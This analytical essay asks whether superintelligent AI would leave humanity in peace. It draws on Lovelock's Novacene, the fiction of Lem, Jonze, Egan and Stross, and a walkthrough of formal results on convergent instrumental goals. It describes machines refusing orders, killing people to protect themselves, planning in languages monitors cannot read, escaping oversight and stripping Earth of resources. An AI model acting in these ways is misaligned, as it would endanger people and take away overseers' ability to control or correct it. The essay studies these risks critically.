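In *Gaia’s Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock sets the maximum average temperature at 47 °C for any kind of life on a planet like Earth, including silicon-based intelligence. The limit comes from the oceans. Warm seas put water vapour into the air, which traps heat and causes more water to evaporate. If the sea surface reached the forties, he thought, this loop would run away and Earth would end up like Venus. On the way there, the water might become supercritical, a state between liquid and gas in which it dissolves rock and which neither chips nor people would survive.

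Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a study of how long the biosphere can last that gives some independent support to the idea that the oceans set the final limit. The study takes 65 °C as the limit for land plants because one grass survives at that temperature in geothermal ground. On that assumption, complex life on land might persist until a runaway greenhouse effect began. So 50 °C isn't a universal limit for organic life, but Lovelock may be right that machines and plants would face the same catastrophe.

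The larger problem is warming short of that catastrophe, because machines can cope with far more of it than farming can. Earth's average temperature is now about 15 °C. If a machine wanted only to keep Earth from ending up like Venus, it could let the planet warm by 10 °C, and the average would still be more than 20 °C below Lovelock's limit.

Lovelock would probably have answered that cyborgs need a margin of safety. He suggested that 30 °C might already be a tipping point, and he thought a warm Earth was less likely to recover from an asteroid strike or a supervolcano. This is a fair reason for a cautious machine to keep the planet cooler than it has to. But the machine would base that margin on the risks to itself, and it might choose a temperature that would kill most people.

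Lovelock had reached nearly the opposite conclusion five years earlier. According to The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* (2014), Lovelock's book argued that a hotter world would be better for electronic life, so people could "relax" about climate change. A few million humans would survive in air-conditioned cities long enough to build the machines. The machines were electronic in both books, so the reversal shows how much the promise of peace depends on the claim that they need a cool planet.

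### Mirrors, plankton and people

Even if machines need a cool planet, they may not need living things to cool it. In Daisyworld, white daisies cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and white paint would do the same. Lovelock himself told *Science Focus* that cyborgs might put up mirrors to reduce the sunlight reaching Earth, and that such projects would be well within their ability.

By a rough calculation, a sunshade about 1.5 million kilometres away, between Earth and the Sun, would need an area of around 1.5 million square kilometres, about the size of Mongolia, to block 1% of Earth's sunlight. At ten grams per square metre, it would weigh 15 million tonnes, less than 1% of the steel the world makes in a year. It would need steering and regular repair, but it would offset the next hundred million years of solar brightening. Replacing everything life does for the climate would take a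 bigger shade, though nobody knows exactly how much bigger. Ten times the area would still be manageable for an industry that builds itself. Mirrors on the ground would be worse for people, because they would have to cover an area rather larger than the Sahara to match the 1% shade.

Lovelock expected cyborgs to use engineering and organic life together, and for a while that makes sense. Forests and plankton already exist, repair themselves and need no upkeep from the machines. Suppose *R* is the resources needed for the most efficient substitute for the biosphere's cooling, and *L* is what the machine gives up by leaving land and sunlight to organic life. An indifferent machine keeps the biosphere only while *R* > *L*. However vital cooling is, the machine has no reason to give up more for the biosphere than a substitute would require, just as nobody pays more for a well than it costs to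 dig another. Better technology lowers *R*, and a growing machine economy raises *L*.

Mustoe, an ecologist, raises a possible counterargument in *Book review of Novacene*. He doesn't see how machines could keep gathering materials and repairing themselves without effectively becoming biological or depending on something that is. If he is right, machines could depend on ecosystems for a very long time. But he points out that a stable ecosystem doesn't require humans. Animals moderated the carbon cycle for millions of years before people existed.

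This is the weakest step in Lovelock's argument. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the *London Review of Books*, found it far from clear that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wondered whether the cyborgs would keep them out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Lovelock himself co-wrote a 1975 article in *New Scientist* that concluded, in Appleyard's paraphrase, that Gaia would carry on without people. People are currently warming the planet, so a cyborg that cared only about temperature would have more reason to stop human industry than to protect it. Mustoe notes that an AI that saw climate change as a threat might decide to end air travel.

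When *Science Focus* asked why cyborgs would need people, Lovelock replied that plants are needed to capture sunlight, and that humans contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". Yet his cyborgs are thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people. He told Appleyard in a newspaper interview that cyborgs would tolerate people because of the useful things people do, but he didn't name any that a cyborg couldn't do better. People would be useful for running the industry that machines depend on, but only until machines could run it themselves.

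### A slow Sun and fast minds

Lovelock's cyborgs also think too fast for the brightening Sun to worry them much. At 10,000 times human speed, several hundred million years would feel like several trillion. When Powell asked him about solar heating for *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* (2019), Lovelock said the time remaining would seem "an absolute eternity" to a cyborg, and that cyborgs might not worry about the heating. If the Novacene lasts only a century, as Appleyard reports, the Sun will brighten by about a millionth of 1% in that time.

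The argument is stronger if it relies on what organic life does now, because Lovelock thought Earth would already be far too hot without it. But if organic life died, the planet would heat slowly. Land plants and soils hold about twice as much carbon as the air, and their decay over decades and centuries might warm the planet by a few degrees. Volcanoes would then take about 10,000 years to add as much carbon dioxide as the air holds today, even if nothing removed any. A cyborg would experience those 10,000 years as a hundred million, so it would have ample time to build a sunshade.

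Sudden disasters give AI a better reason to preserve the biosphere. An asteroid or a supervolcano could damage the climate within months, and a planet with both living and artificial cooling would be safer than a planet with only one. Keeping the biosphere as a backup might be sensible for a long time, but this would be a reason to keep forests and plankton, not cities.

A more urgent threat would come from the waste heat of the machines' own industry. If it doubled every year, it could within seven years match the extra heat that the Sun takes a hundred million years to add. Forests and plankton can't carry away waste heat, so cyborgs that wanted a cool Earth would have to restrict their growth or move most of their industry into space. Lovelock's premise therefore supports departure more strongly than he seems to have noticed, even for a machine that had no use for organic life. Departure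 would protect people only if it began well before Earth became too hot for humans.

### Dependence as a ground for peace

Many of the objections to the book concern Gaia itself. Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022) argues that Gaia can keep the peace only if she literally exists as a power. Lovelock's argument doesn't require this. The cyborgs would have a reason to protect the biosphere as long as living things have a large effect on the climate, and the London Review of Books, which called the book "a bit nuts", accepted that they do. The stronger claim, that life reliably regulates the climate, is in dispute. Watson, the co-creator of Daisyworld, came to suspect that Earth may have been lucky, since complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate stayed stable. If he is right, a cautious cyborg would have less reason to rely on life to regulate the climate and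 more reason to build its own means of doing so.

Even if Gaia theory were entirely correct, the cyborgs' need for organic life would not give humans leverage over them. Dependence restrains a stronger party when the weaker one can withhold something, as workers do when they strike, or as grid operators could by switching off a data centre. People have no such control over plankton, and those who sabotaged the biosphere to put pressure on the cyborgs would be among the first to die. The cyborgs could therefore manage organic life without bargaining with anyone, as farmers manage cattle for their own convenience even though the farm depends on them. That would be AI rule, similar to the zookeeper scenario among Tegmark's futures.

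Lovelock didn't deny that the dependence would end. The London Review of Books complained that the book was fatalistic about human suffering and never considered that people might stop burning fossil fuels in time to save their civilisation. When Powell asked how he could be optimistic about a post-human age, Lovelock answered that for someone over a hundred, an optimistic view was the only one worth having. Like Moravec, he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, and he wanted intelligence to survive above all else.

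## Machines that outgrow people in fiction: Golem XIV and Her

In the scenarios of Moravec and Lovelock, machines go or stay because of physical needs such as sunlight, ore and a cool planet. In fiction, they often leave because they have become so much faster and cleverer than people that human affairs no longer interest them. Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* and Spike Jonze's film *Her* explore this idea in unusual detail. Lem's main character is a military computer that would rather do philosophy, and Jonze's is an operating system that falls in love with its owner and then outgrows him.

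### A strategist that refuses to fight

Lem presents the story as a volume of lectures by a computer called Golem XIV. Two fictional scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explain the lectures, Irving Creve in an introduction written in 2027 and Richard Popp in an afterword written in 2047. The collection *Imaginary Magnitude* contains the complete English translation.

In their history, the Pentagon wants a machine strategist that will keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. The builders breed it through a greatly accelerated evolution of artificial minds, run at night when the federal computer network is mostly idle. Sixty-five generations go by in about a decade. Instead of teaching the machines ethics, the builders put obedience into their structure, much as evolution put the sex drive into people. They expect the machines to serve the national interest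 and follow the President's decisions. The government ridicules Eldon Patch, a professor who warns that a clever enough machine could cross an "axiological threshold", beyond which it can question any value its makers gave it. He warns that if such a machine couldn't refuse a command outright, it could find a way round it.

Patch turns out to be right. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, then insults three members of a Senate commission and is dismantled. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells a group of military experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it too. Honest Annie, an even more powerful machine whose name is short for "annihilator", stops answering anyone after nine months of education. The country has spent $276 billion on machines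 that turned out to be philosophers.

Curiosity drives Golem and is the one trait it shares with people. It has no ambition, fear or affection. In Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, a comment on the book, Lem explains that while writing the lectures he came to think a mind could exist without a personality. Golem can imitate a personality, but doing so would constrain its thinking. Popp recalls that Golem rejected all emotional attachments because it couldn't return them. If it had shown affection, it would have been like a foreigner copying his host's manners.

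One of Lem's fictional experts explains the refusal by claiming that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence could want nothing more than to win wars for the Pentagon. But Lem's plot doesn't depend on the expert's claim. The machine's builders wanted it to be able to revise its own programme, as people can and insects can't, and they gave it loyalties in the form of instincts that it could examine and work around. A machine built this way might well lose its loyalties, though Lem doesn't explain why its curiosity would remain.

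Golem stays in contact with people for years. It could keep increasing its intelligence, but it pauses at a level where it can still converse with people, and it lectures at MIT to guests it has chosen for their intellect. During this time it depends on people for power from the grid and for a thick dome, which it has MIT build to shield it from cosmic radiation. Popp suspects that the money for the dome came so easily because the Pentagon still secretly hoped to find a use for the machine.

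Golem and Honest Annie withdraw a few hours after Golem's last lecture. At 2:10 in the morning, Golem's power use rises to 90% of the permitted maximum for nine minutes, Honest Annie's rises to 40% above normal, and then both drop to zero. All the hardware is still in place. A month later, investigators find a worn contact and traces of radioactivity in the circuits, and most of them conclude that the machines damaged themselves on purpose so that nobody could revive them.

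Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, a summary on the official Lem website, calls the departure inexplicable, but Popp offers two reasons. Golem could not transform itself any further on this planet, for purely physical reasons, and it had concluded that there was no point in helping people who defend themselves against help. Both reasons reflect Golem's view that living planets are nests that intelligence eventually leaves. Popp isn't certain that the departure succeeded. The two machines may have gone on some invisible journey, or died trying to reach a higher level of intelligence. People on Earth can't tell which, because either outcome would leave the same silent machine. When Popp returns years later, he finds that nobody visits it, yet there is no dust on the glass.

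### Honest Annie and the flies

While the machines are still active, a secret group called the Hussites, short for "Humanity Salvation Squad", decides to destroy them. The group wants to rescue humanity from what it sees as captivity, though one machine gives lectures and the other says nothing.

The Hussites plan to drive a truck full of dynamite into the car park under the MIT building. On the first attempt, the truck's brakes jam. Next, the radio meant to steer the truck and set off the load breaks down. Then the two people in charge fall ill with meningitis, and the next day an exploding gas tank burns the group that replaces them. Finally, the dynamite goes off while the Hussites are loading it, and four of them die. A physicist in the group marks the accidents on a map and finds that each was farther from MIT than the one before.

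Popp blames Honest Annie because he thinks Golem would have been subtle enough to escape suspicion. He compares her to a person at work who waves a fly away and, if it keeps coming back, gets up and swats it without wondering what it wanted. She has nothing against people and leaves them alone unless they disturb her. When they do, she uses a little more force each time until they stop.

Honest Annie is close to an indifferent AI in the strict sense. She doesn't hate people, want to rule them or want anything they own, but four people still die. Nothing in her goals limits how far she would go if the attacks continued. The Hussites do continue, and spend almost a year building an atomic bomb, which they plan to hide in a large city until the government destroys both machines. The bomb is on a truck to Nevada for a demonstration explosion when the driver hears on the radio that Golem has "died".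 Popp doesn't know what Annie would have done if the government had given in to the blackmail, but he thinks it could have ended in catastrophe.

In the story, people start the conflict. An AI that only wants to be left alone is dangerous if people can threaten it and are frightened enough to try. Lem avoids the final confrontation by having the machines leave in time, though Popp insists that they didn't leave because of the plot against them.

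Golem has a restraint that Annie lacks. It regards violence as senseless, like trying to solve a geometry problem by force, rather than as immoral. This is only partly reassuring, because force sometimes does work, as when it stops a man with a bomb. Popp believes that Golem had also decided, before its last lecture, that humanity wouldn't share the fate of the flies. If so, people survived because Golem decided in their favour, for reasons they could only guess at.

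### How Samantha leaves

Theodore Twombly, the hero of *Her*, writes personal letters for other people and is going through a divorce. He buys a new operating system, which calls itself Samantha. Her personality draws on those of the programmers who wrote her, and it grows with experience. Samantha thus inherited human motives, which gives Jonze an answer to where a machine's boredom or longing could come from.

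In Jonze's screenplay for *Her* (2013), Theodore and the AI Samantha drift apart. At a picnic, Samantha tells Theodore's friends that she used to worry about not having a body but now loves it, because she can be everywhere at once and isn't stuck in something that will inevitably die. The humans laugh awkwardly. On a train, she asks Theodore to guess how many trees are on a mountain. He says 792, then 2,000, and she tells him there are 35,829.

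Next, in a snowbound cabin, Theodore wakes to find that Samantha has befriended a "hyper-intelligent" version of Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of operating systems in California built this version by feeding everything Watts wrote into an operating system. Samantha and the new Watts have been holding a few dozen conversations at once, trying to help each other with feelings that nobody has had before and that no words describe. She says she is changing faster now and finds it unsettling. Then she politely asks Theodore whether he minds if she talks to Watts "post-verbally". He hears tones and static, and goes for a walk.

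Later, Theodore tries to call her at lunch, but his device can't find the operating system. He runs out of the building in a panic. When Samantha calls back, she explains that she shut down for an upgrade that she and a group of other operating systems had written, which lets them "move past matter as our processing platform". Theodore asks whether she wrote it with her think tank, and she replies that it was a different group. He then asks whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. This has happened over the past few weeks, and she says she can't stop it.

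Samantha suspends all her other conversations to say goodbye to Theodore, and tells him that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but is reading so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. She says she now finds herself in those spaces, outside the physical world. She can't explain where that is, but asks him to find her if he ever gets there. His neighbour Amy has lost her own operating system the same night, and the two sit on the roof and watch the sun come up.

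### Speed and language as reasons to go

Samantha's image of the slow book can be put into numbers. People speak about 150 words a minute, or one word every 0.4 seconds. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the rate Lovelock expected of his cyborgs, the gap from one word to the next would feel like more than an hour. At a million times human speed, the gap would feel like about four and a half days, and a ten-minute conversation would feel like 19 years.

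This is a weak reason for Samantha to leave, because she can already talk to Theodore using very little of her attention. When he asks how many others she is talking to, he has at most one 8,317th of it, or about 0.012%. If one conversation uses an amount of capacity *c* and her total capacity is *C*, it takes up the fraction *c*/*C*, which shrinks as she grows. Growth makes human company duller, but that company also takes up a smaller share of her capacity. A superintelligence that enjoyed it even slightly could leave a tiny part of itself behind to keep talking. Samantha's own explanation is about who she has become and hardly mentions the capacity these conversations use.

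Lem's Golem XIV explains better than Her why a machine would stop talking to people. Golem can talk to people only because it has paused its growth, so to keep talking it would have to give up all further development. Still, it might have left a simpler program behind to lecture at MIT. A machine would fall completely silent only if it placed no value on human company or had some reason to think that contact does harm.

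Language is a stronger barrier than speed. Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008) shows how a language gap could open. A billionaire, Daniel Cliff, breeds crab-like digital creatures, the Phites, in a simulated world. At full speed, they think millions of times faster than he does. His software translates their speech by tracking activity in their simulated brains, which works as long as they talk about food, weather, sex and death. Then the Phites learn to improve their own brains, and the improved ones adopt a denser, more abstract language. Cliff's staff freeze the simulated world and hire a dozen more linguists, but after six months they still can't translate the language, even with a complete record of every brain. The Phites who invented the improvement had tried thousands of small changes on one another and felt the results, and they put hardly any of what they learned into words.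 One of Cliff's staff points out that humans may not have matching concepts for half of what the Phites say.

Machines that share a language people can't follow have a reason to prefer one another's company, and they can plan in private. Theodore learns about the move beyond matter only because his device stops working. Cliff's monitoring software, the Thought Police, watches the Phites constantly, but they still escape. Real AI models that communicated in a code people couldn't read would pose the same problem. Whether the secrecy is harmless depends entirely on what the machines are planning, which people can no longer check.

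A machine that left people because they were too slow would also find travelling through space, as in Moravec's kind of departure, too slow. Cliff considers letting the Phites use a telescope, but pointing it would take an eternity of their time. For a mind a million times faster than a person, a seven-month flight to Mars would feel like nearly 600,000 years. It could sleep through the journey, but any rivals that stayed at home would use those years to get ahead. The slowness of space travel may be why Lem, Jonze and Egan all send their machines somewhere outside ordinary space.

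### What has to be true for everyone to part as friends

The departures in *Golem XIV* and *Her* depend on the machines having no lasting use for hardware or energy on Earth, agreeing with one another about going, and keeping enough goodwill not to hurt anyone as they leave. They also depend on the people who built the machines letting them go.

The assumption about hardware is the one that makes the endings peaceful, and it is the least plausible physically. As far as anyone knows, every computation needs some physical system to hold its memory and change its state. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must also release a minimum amount of heat,

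*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erased very little could get by on very little energy, but it would still need matter or radiation of some kind to exist in. Jonze doesn't explain how the upgrade gets round this. Lem only hints at an answer, since Honest Annie normally generates her own power by some means that nobody else understands.

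Without the upgrade, *Her* would probably become a story about property. Samantha would need to run on computers whose owner was paying for electricity and getting no service in return. The owner would want to wipe the machines and sell them to new customers. Samantha would then have to give up, strike a deal or defend the servers, and defending them might require her to treat people much as Honest Annie did.

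In Golem XIV, only two machines have to agree to leave, which is fairly easy to arrange, although even Golem found Honest Annie difficult to deal with. In Her, every operating system the company has sold has to agree. Suppose there are a million of them and each decides on its own, with one chance in 100,000 of preferring to stay. The chance that they all leave is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.005%. For all of them to go, they would almost certainly have to decide together, which is possible for copies of the same software in constant contact, or some would have to make the others come. One that stayed would do no harm in the film, but in a less gentle world a single ambitious machine could take over whatever the others left behind.

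In *Her*, Samantha clearly wishes Theodore well. Weeks before she leaves, she sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, who accepts it and makes it into a book. Because she cares about him, the film doesn't show how an indifferent AI would behave. The parting is also peaceful partly because the operating systems don't seem to run anything vital. On the last night the city is quiet and a car drives down the boulevard. When Theodore dictates a letter of apology to his former wife, an ordinary text program takes it down. If the operating systems had been running the power grid and the hospitals, their departure could have killed a lot of people, however affectionate the farewell.

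Lem examines the assumption that the machines' makers would consent to the parting, and Jonze does not. The company that sold the operating systems plays no part in the ending of *Her*, and the film stops at dawn, before anyone could build a replacement. In *Golem XIV*, somebody at the Pentagon orders soldiers to dismantle both machines, but the armed guards on the site won't let them. Two years of public inquiry follow, and a court decides that the machines' refusals were an inevitable result of the way artificial intelligence had evolved, not sabotage. Golem XIV survives, unlike Golem XII, because its guards protect it and the Pentagon still hopes it will be useful.

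### A less friendly exit

*Crystal Nights* keeps the outgrown maker but drops most of these assumptions. The Phites have good reason to resent Cliff. He starved hundreds of millions of their ancestors' tribes to force them to develop language. When he realised they could grieve, he made them immortal, but also infertile to save space. He then reveals himself to one of them, Primo, and says that the Phites must build a bigger computer before they can have children again. Primo replies that Cliff seems to have been badly prepared, and asks why he couldn't have left the task to his grandchildren. Cliff answers that a war is coming among his own people and he needs the Phites as allies. He also expects them to make him greater in return.

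The Phites want children, but they need more computing power to have them. Cliff gives them remote control of a small laboratory so that they can learn real physics and build a better computer. Within about a day they catch up with human particle physics, and then they create a separate small universe and pull the processors into it. The link to it shrinks until it is smaller than an atom and falls through the Earth. Cliff, who is in the lift on his way down to watch, suffers burns to 60% of his body.

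Egan's creatures, the Phites, still need hardware, so they take it with them. His physicists aren't sure that the Phites will find any energy at the other end, and think they may have to sleep until the first stars form. The Phites all live on the same processors, so any who would rather have stayed have to go too. They don't ask their maker, because he would certainly have objected. A reviewer in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) couldn't help cheering when the created beings found a "third way" that was neither service nor revenge like that of Frankenstein's monster.

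This fits the definition of a peaceful separation because people survive, the Earth is unharmed and the Phites run their own affairs. But the Phites set off a new kind of explosion under San Francisco without asking anyone, and the reader never learns how close it came to being larger. Cliff is already thinking, in his hospital bed, about the workers he will need for his next universe.

### The same machines, still hungry

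*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), a novel about three generations of one family, includes a small peaceful departure near the beginning. According to *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022), the hero gets a call from what claims to be a Russian AI that wants to defect. The callers are really uploaded brain scans of California spiny lobsters that want to get away from human interference. He puts them in touch with an entrepreneur who needs an AI to crew a space project. The arrangement gives both sides what they want, so nobody has a reason to stop the lobsters from leaving.

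The later machines descend partly from uploaded people and automated companies. They outgrow humanity as thoroughly as Samantha does, and their economy becomes too complicated for any ordinary human to take part in. But they still run on matter and sunlight, and they want as much of both as they can get. They dismantle the inner planets to build shells of computing material around the Sun. Kirkus Reviews describes such machines as microscopic intelligences that convert all spare mass into copies of themselves. The humans have to leave, moving first to floating cities in Saturn's atmosphere and then looking for a way out of the Solar System.

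In both Jonze's *Her* and Stross's *Accelerando*, people have become too slow and too simple to be very important to the machines around them. *Her* ends with a tearful goodbye, while in *Accelerando* humanity loses the inner planets. Stross's machines don't need to be any crueller than Jonze's to cause this, because most of the difference comes from Jonze's decision to let his machines exist without physical matter.

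### What a story can and can't establish

Fiction is good at showing that a motive is coherent. The mind in *Golem XIV* has a reason to walk away from a planet it could take, because it wants to understand the universe, thinks Earth is the wrong place to do so, and sees no use in conquest. People sometimes object that a superintelligence would have no such reason, but these motives are consistent with one another, and Honest Annie's indifference is just as coherent. Lem also shows how the mind would behave towards soldiers, admirers and terrorists, which a definition in a philosophy paper wouldn't do.

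A coherent motive may still be very rare. A writer decides what the machines in a story want and can change the laws of physics to let them have it. Extra detail also makes a story feel more likely, although each detail is one more thing that has to be true and so can only make the story less likely. If each of the four assumptions behind *Golem XIV* and *Her* had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6% of the time. These odds are only illustrative, and the assumption about hardware is probably much less likely than that even chance. *Crystal Nights* suggests that a departure could happen without some of the other assumptions, though in Egan's story it requires a new universe.

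Writers also choose endings for reasons unrelated to forecasting. A love story needs a parting and a survivor to grieve it. Lem said readers should take the tale of Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

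## A formal argument that an indifferent AI would not leave people alone

Golem XIV spares Earth because Lem gave it no use for the planet. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved that a powerful agent indifferent to a region of the universe will take resources from it whenever doing so yields more than it uses up and the surplus is useful elsewhere. The mathematics is easy, and they expected readers who already believed the conclusion to find the theorems trivial. But they had to state every assumption, so readers can see which ones would have to be false for an AI to part peacefully from humanity.

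### Regions, resources and strategies

The model universe consists of regions, each with its own state. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses one action for each. The resources it puts into a region limit what it can do there. The action and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back.

Resources include energy and matter, but also technology, since some actions require the right machines. The model also covers space travel, because the agent may be unable to affect a distant region until it has used the resources needed to reach it.

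A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations from start to finish, and it is feasible if the agent never uses resources it doesn't have. The agent scores a strategy by how it leaves the regions at the end,

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

where *s*₁ is the final state of region 1 and *U*₁(*s*₁) is the value the agent puts on that state. It then carries out a feasible strategy with the highest total.

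Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't explain how the agent finds this strategy. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where a person can be confident that the program will win without being able to predict its next move.

### Cheap lunches

The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state the region could be in equally. Anything it does there is only a means to something elsewhere. A null action is one that produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that always gives back the resources the agent put in and at some point gives back more. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make and later give it back. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

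Lemma 1 concerns an agent with a feasible strategy that takes only null actions in some region. If the region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy isn't using elsewhere, the agent can add the cheap lunch to its strategy. If the agent is indifferent to the region, the result is exactly as good as before.

The proof goes through the time steps one by one. The cheap lunch returns whatever resources it uses, so at each step the agent has at least as much as it would have had under the old strategy. It can therefore still do everything it planned in the other regions, which end up in the same states as before. The neglected region may end up in a very different state, but the agent doesn't care what happens there.

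Theorem 1 follows. If the old strategy was optimal, so is the new one, which means at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region. A free lunch needs no resources, so the agent can add it to any strategy.

This shows only that the agent wouldn't mind taking something from the region, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it must. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without using anything from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region gives the agent enough resources to do better than *u*, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region, because a strategy that takes nothing can't do better than *u*.

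Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ*u* be the largest difference that any change in the region could make to the agent's score. If the resources from the region would raise its score elsewhere by more than Δ*u*, the agent still takes them.

### An example with two regions

Suppose humans live in region H, and the agent cares only about a distant region F, where each unit of resources is worth one point. The agent starts with 1 unit. If it sends this straight to F, it finishes with 1 point. If it first uses the unit to strip H of resources, it gets the unit back with 2 more, sends all 3 to F, and finishes with 3 points, so it strips H.

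Making F richer doesn't change this. If the agent can also collect a million units in F, it chooses between 1,000,001 points and 1,000,003, so it still strips H. This is the paper's answer to Tipler's claim that AIs will leave because they have the whole universe to expand into. To conclude that the agent would ignore Earth, one would have to show that stripping Earth would take more resources than it yields.

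The agent spares H only if it values H intact at more than the 2 points it could gain in F. If it valued H at 1.9 points, sparing H would give it a total of 2.9, which is less than the 3 it would get by not sparing H. Some concern for people is therefore not enough to protect them if the resources they live on are worth more to the agent elsewhere.

### How much the agent takes

Theorem 2 doesn't show that the agent makes H uninhabitable. A machine that removed one truckload of sand from the Sahara and used it elsewhere would satisfy the theorem. The agent would take everything only if each further unit were also worth more than the resources used to extract it.

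This is true in the "Bit Universe", the paper's worked example. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Say there are two regions, H and F, of four bits each, and F contains four 0s. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two of the bits in F to get the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the four bits in H instead, it can turn all four bits in F into 1s. The paper proves that an agent indifferent to one region will burn all of that region's bits, or all but one, as long as the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as a single region has bits.

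An agent that cares about H doesn't necessarily leave it alone either. It turns as many of H's bits as it can into 1s and burns the rest, so at most one 0 remains. Inhabitants who wanted the pattern 0110 would almost certainly not get it. A peaceful separation therefore requires the AI to value Earth in a condition in which people can live, since an AI could value the planet highly as an ice sculpture and still ruin it.

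On the real Earth, according to the paper, an average square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it contain roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning all the biomass, including the forests, would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land. A machine with 20% efficient solar panels could collect this amount in 50 days, so the land would be more valuable to it than the biomass.

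These figures describe what Earth offers but leave out the resources needed to take it. The paper points out that people have always managed to get more out of Earth than they put in, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same. This is convincing if the superintelligence only has to mine and build, but less convincing if people fight back.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, people are part of the state of H, and the agent knows in advance how H will respond to whatever it does. Resistance can therefore increase the resources needed to strip H, but it can't surprise the agent. Suppose instead that people have a chance *p* of defeating the agent if it attacks, and that a defeated agent loses everything. Stripping H is then worth 3(1 − *p*) points on average, so the agent attacks if *p* is less than two-thirds. If it also has the million units in F to lose, it attacks only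 if *p* is below about two in a million.

So a very small risk might deter an agent that is rich elsewhere and has little to gain from Earth. But *p* would probably fall as the agent grew, and if its industry were spread across the Solar System, people on Earth might be unable to threaten most of it.

The model does allow trade. Critics such as Mark Waser have argued that intelligent systems will become ethical because cooperation benefits them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would cooperate while this was the easiest way to get resources from people. But they think it is reasonable to expect this only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

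Another simplification is that only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. It also acts in every region at every step, so work in H never reduces what it can do in F. A real AI might decide to use its machines for something better than a small job on Earth. But if delay mattered, the AI would also have a stronger reason to start with Earth, so dropping the first assumption could make things worse for people.

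In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. In reality, an AI could take nothing from Earth and still block its sunlight. The paper acknowledges that such sharp boundaries are unrealistic, that the model handles other powerful agents badly, and that it may reveal little about what a machine with limited knowledge would find a way to do.

*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a forum post that explains the paper, claims that the paper proved instrumental convergence. One reader objected that a proof about a toy model can't establish a claim about the world, and that someone still has to check how much the result depends on the details. The reader still expected the result to hold in many other models and to matter in reality.

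### Goals that can be satisfied

Theorem 2 applies only if the agent can use what it takes. If F has room for just 1 unit, the agent's goal is complete once it has sent that unit, and it gains nothing by stripping H. But Theorem 1 still applies, so a strategy that strips H is just as good as one that doesn't. An indifferent agent with nothing left to achieve has no reason to attack people, but it also has no reason to avoid harming them by accident.

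An AI may have unlimited use for resources even if its goal sounds limited. An AI that wanted exactly ten paperclips could make them in an afternoon, but it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. More cameras, more guards and a better theory of counting might raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that maximises its chance of success can indefinitely keep using more resources to raise that chance.

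In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong considered a "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result reaches some target. If the target is nine paperclips, the agent can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argued that such an agent could easily reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well on average as any satisficer with the same goal, and for a program that can edit itself, the rewrite may be simpler than working out a plan.

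One of his readers illustrated this with a game show. Sally is content if she expects to win at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, he gives her ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected winnings to nine. Sally therefore reaches her target only by becoming a maximiser before the game starts.

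This works because Sally begins below her target. Other readers objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to change, and that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself count as good enough, but that doesn't mean the agent would do it. A satisficer may accept many plans, including living quietly and conquering the Solar System, and the definition doesn't determine which one it picks.

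Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He wrote that if a very lazy person could create hard-working genies, doing so might be the laziest option. In the same way, an AI content with very little might build a successor that wants more. This is a serious possibility, but an AI that valued its own survival would have a reason not to build something that might dismantle it for materials.

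His simpler argument is that companies would replace an AI that left people alone. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. A contented AI solves fewer hard problems and earns less money, so companies would keep building AIs until they had a more ambitious one. If he is right, a peaceful separation has to last after companies build later AIs, as well as when the first one leaves.

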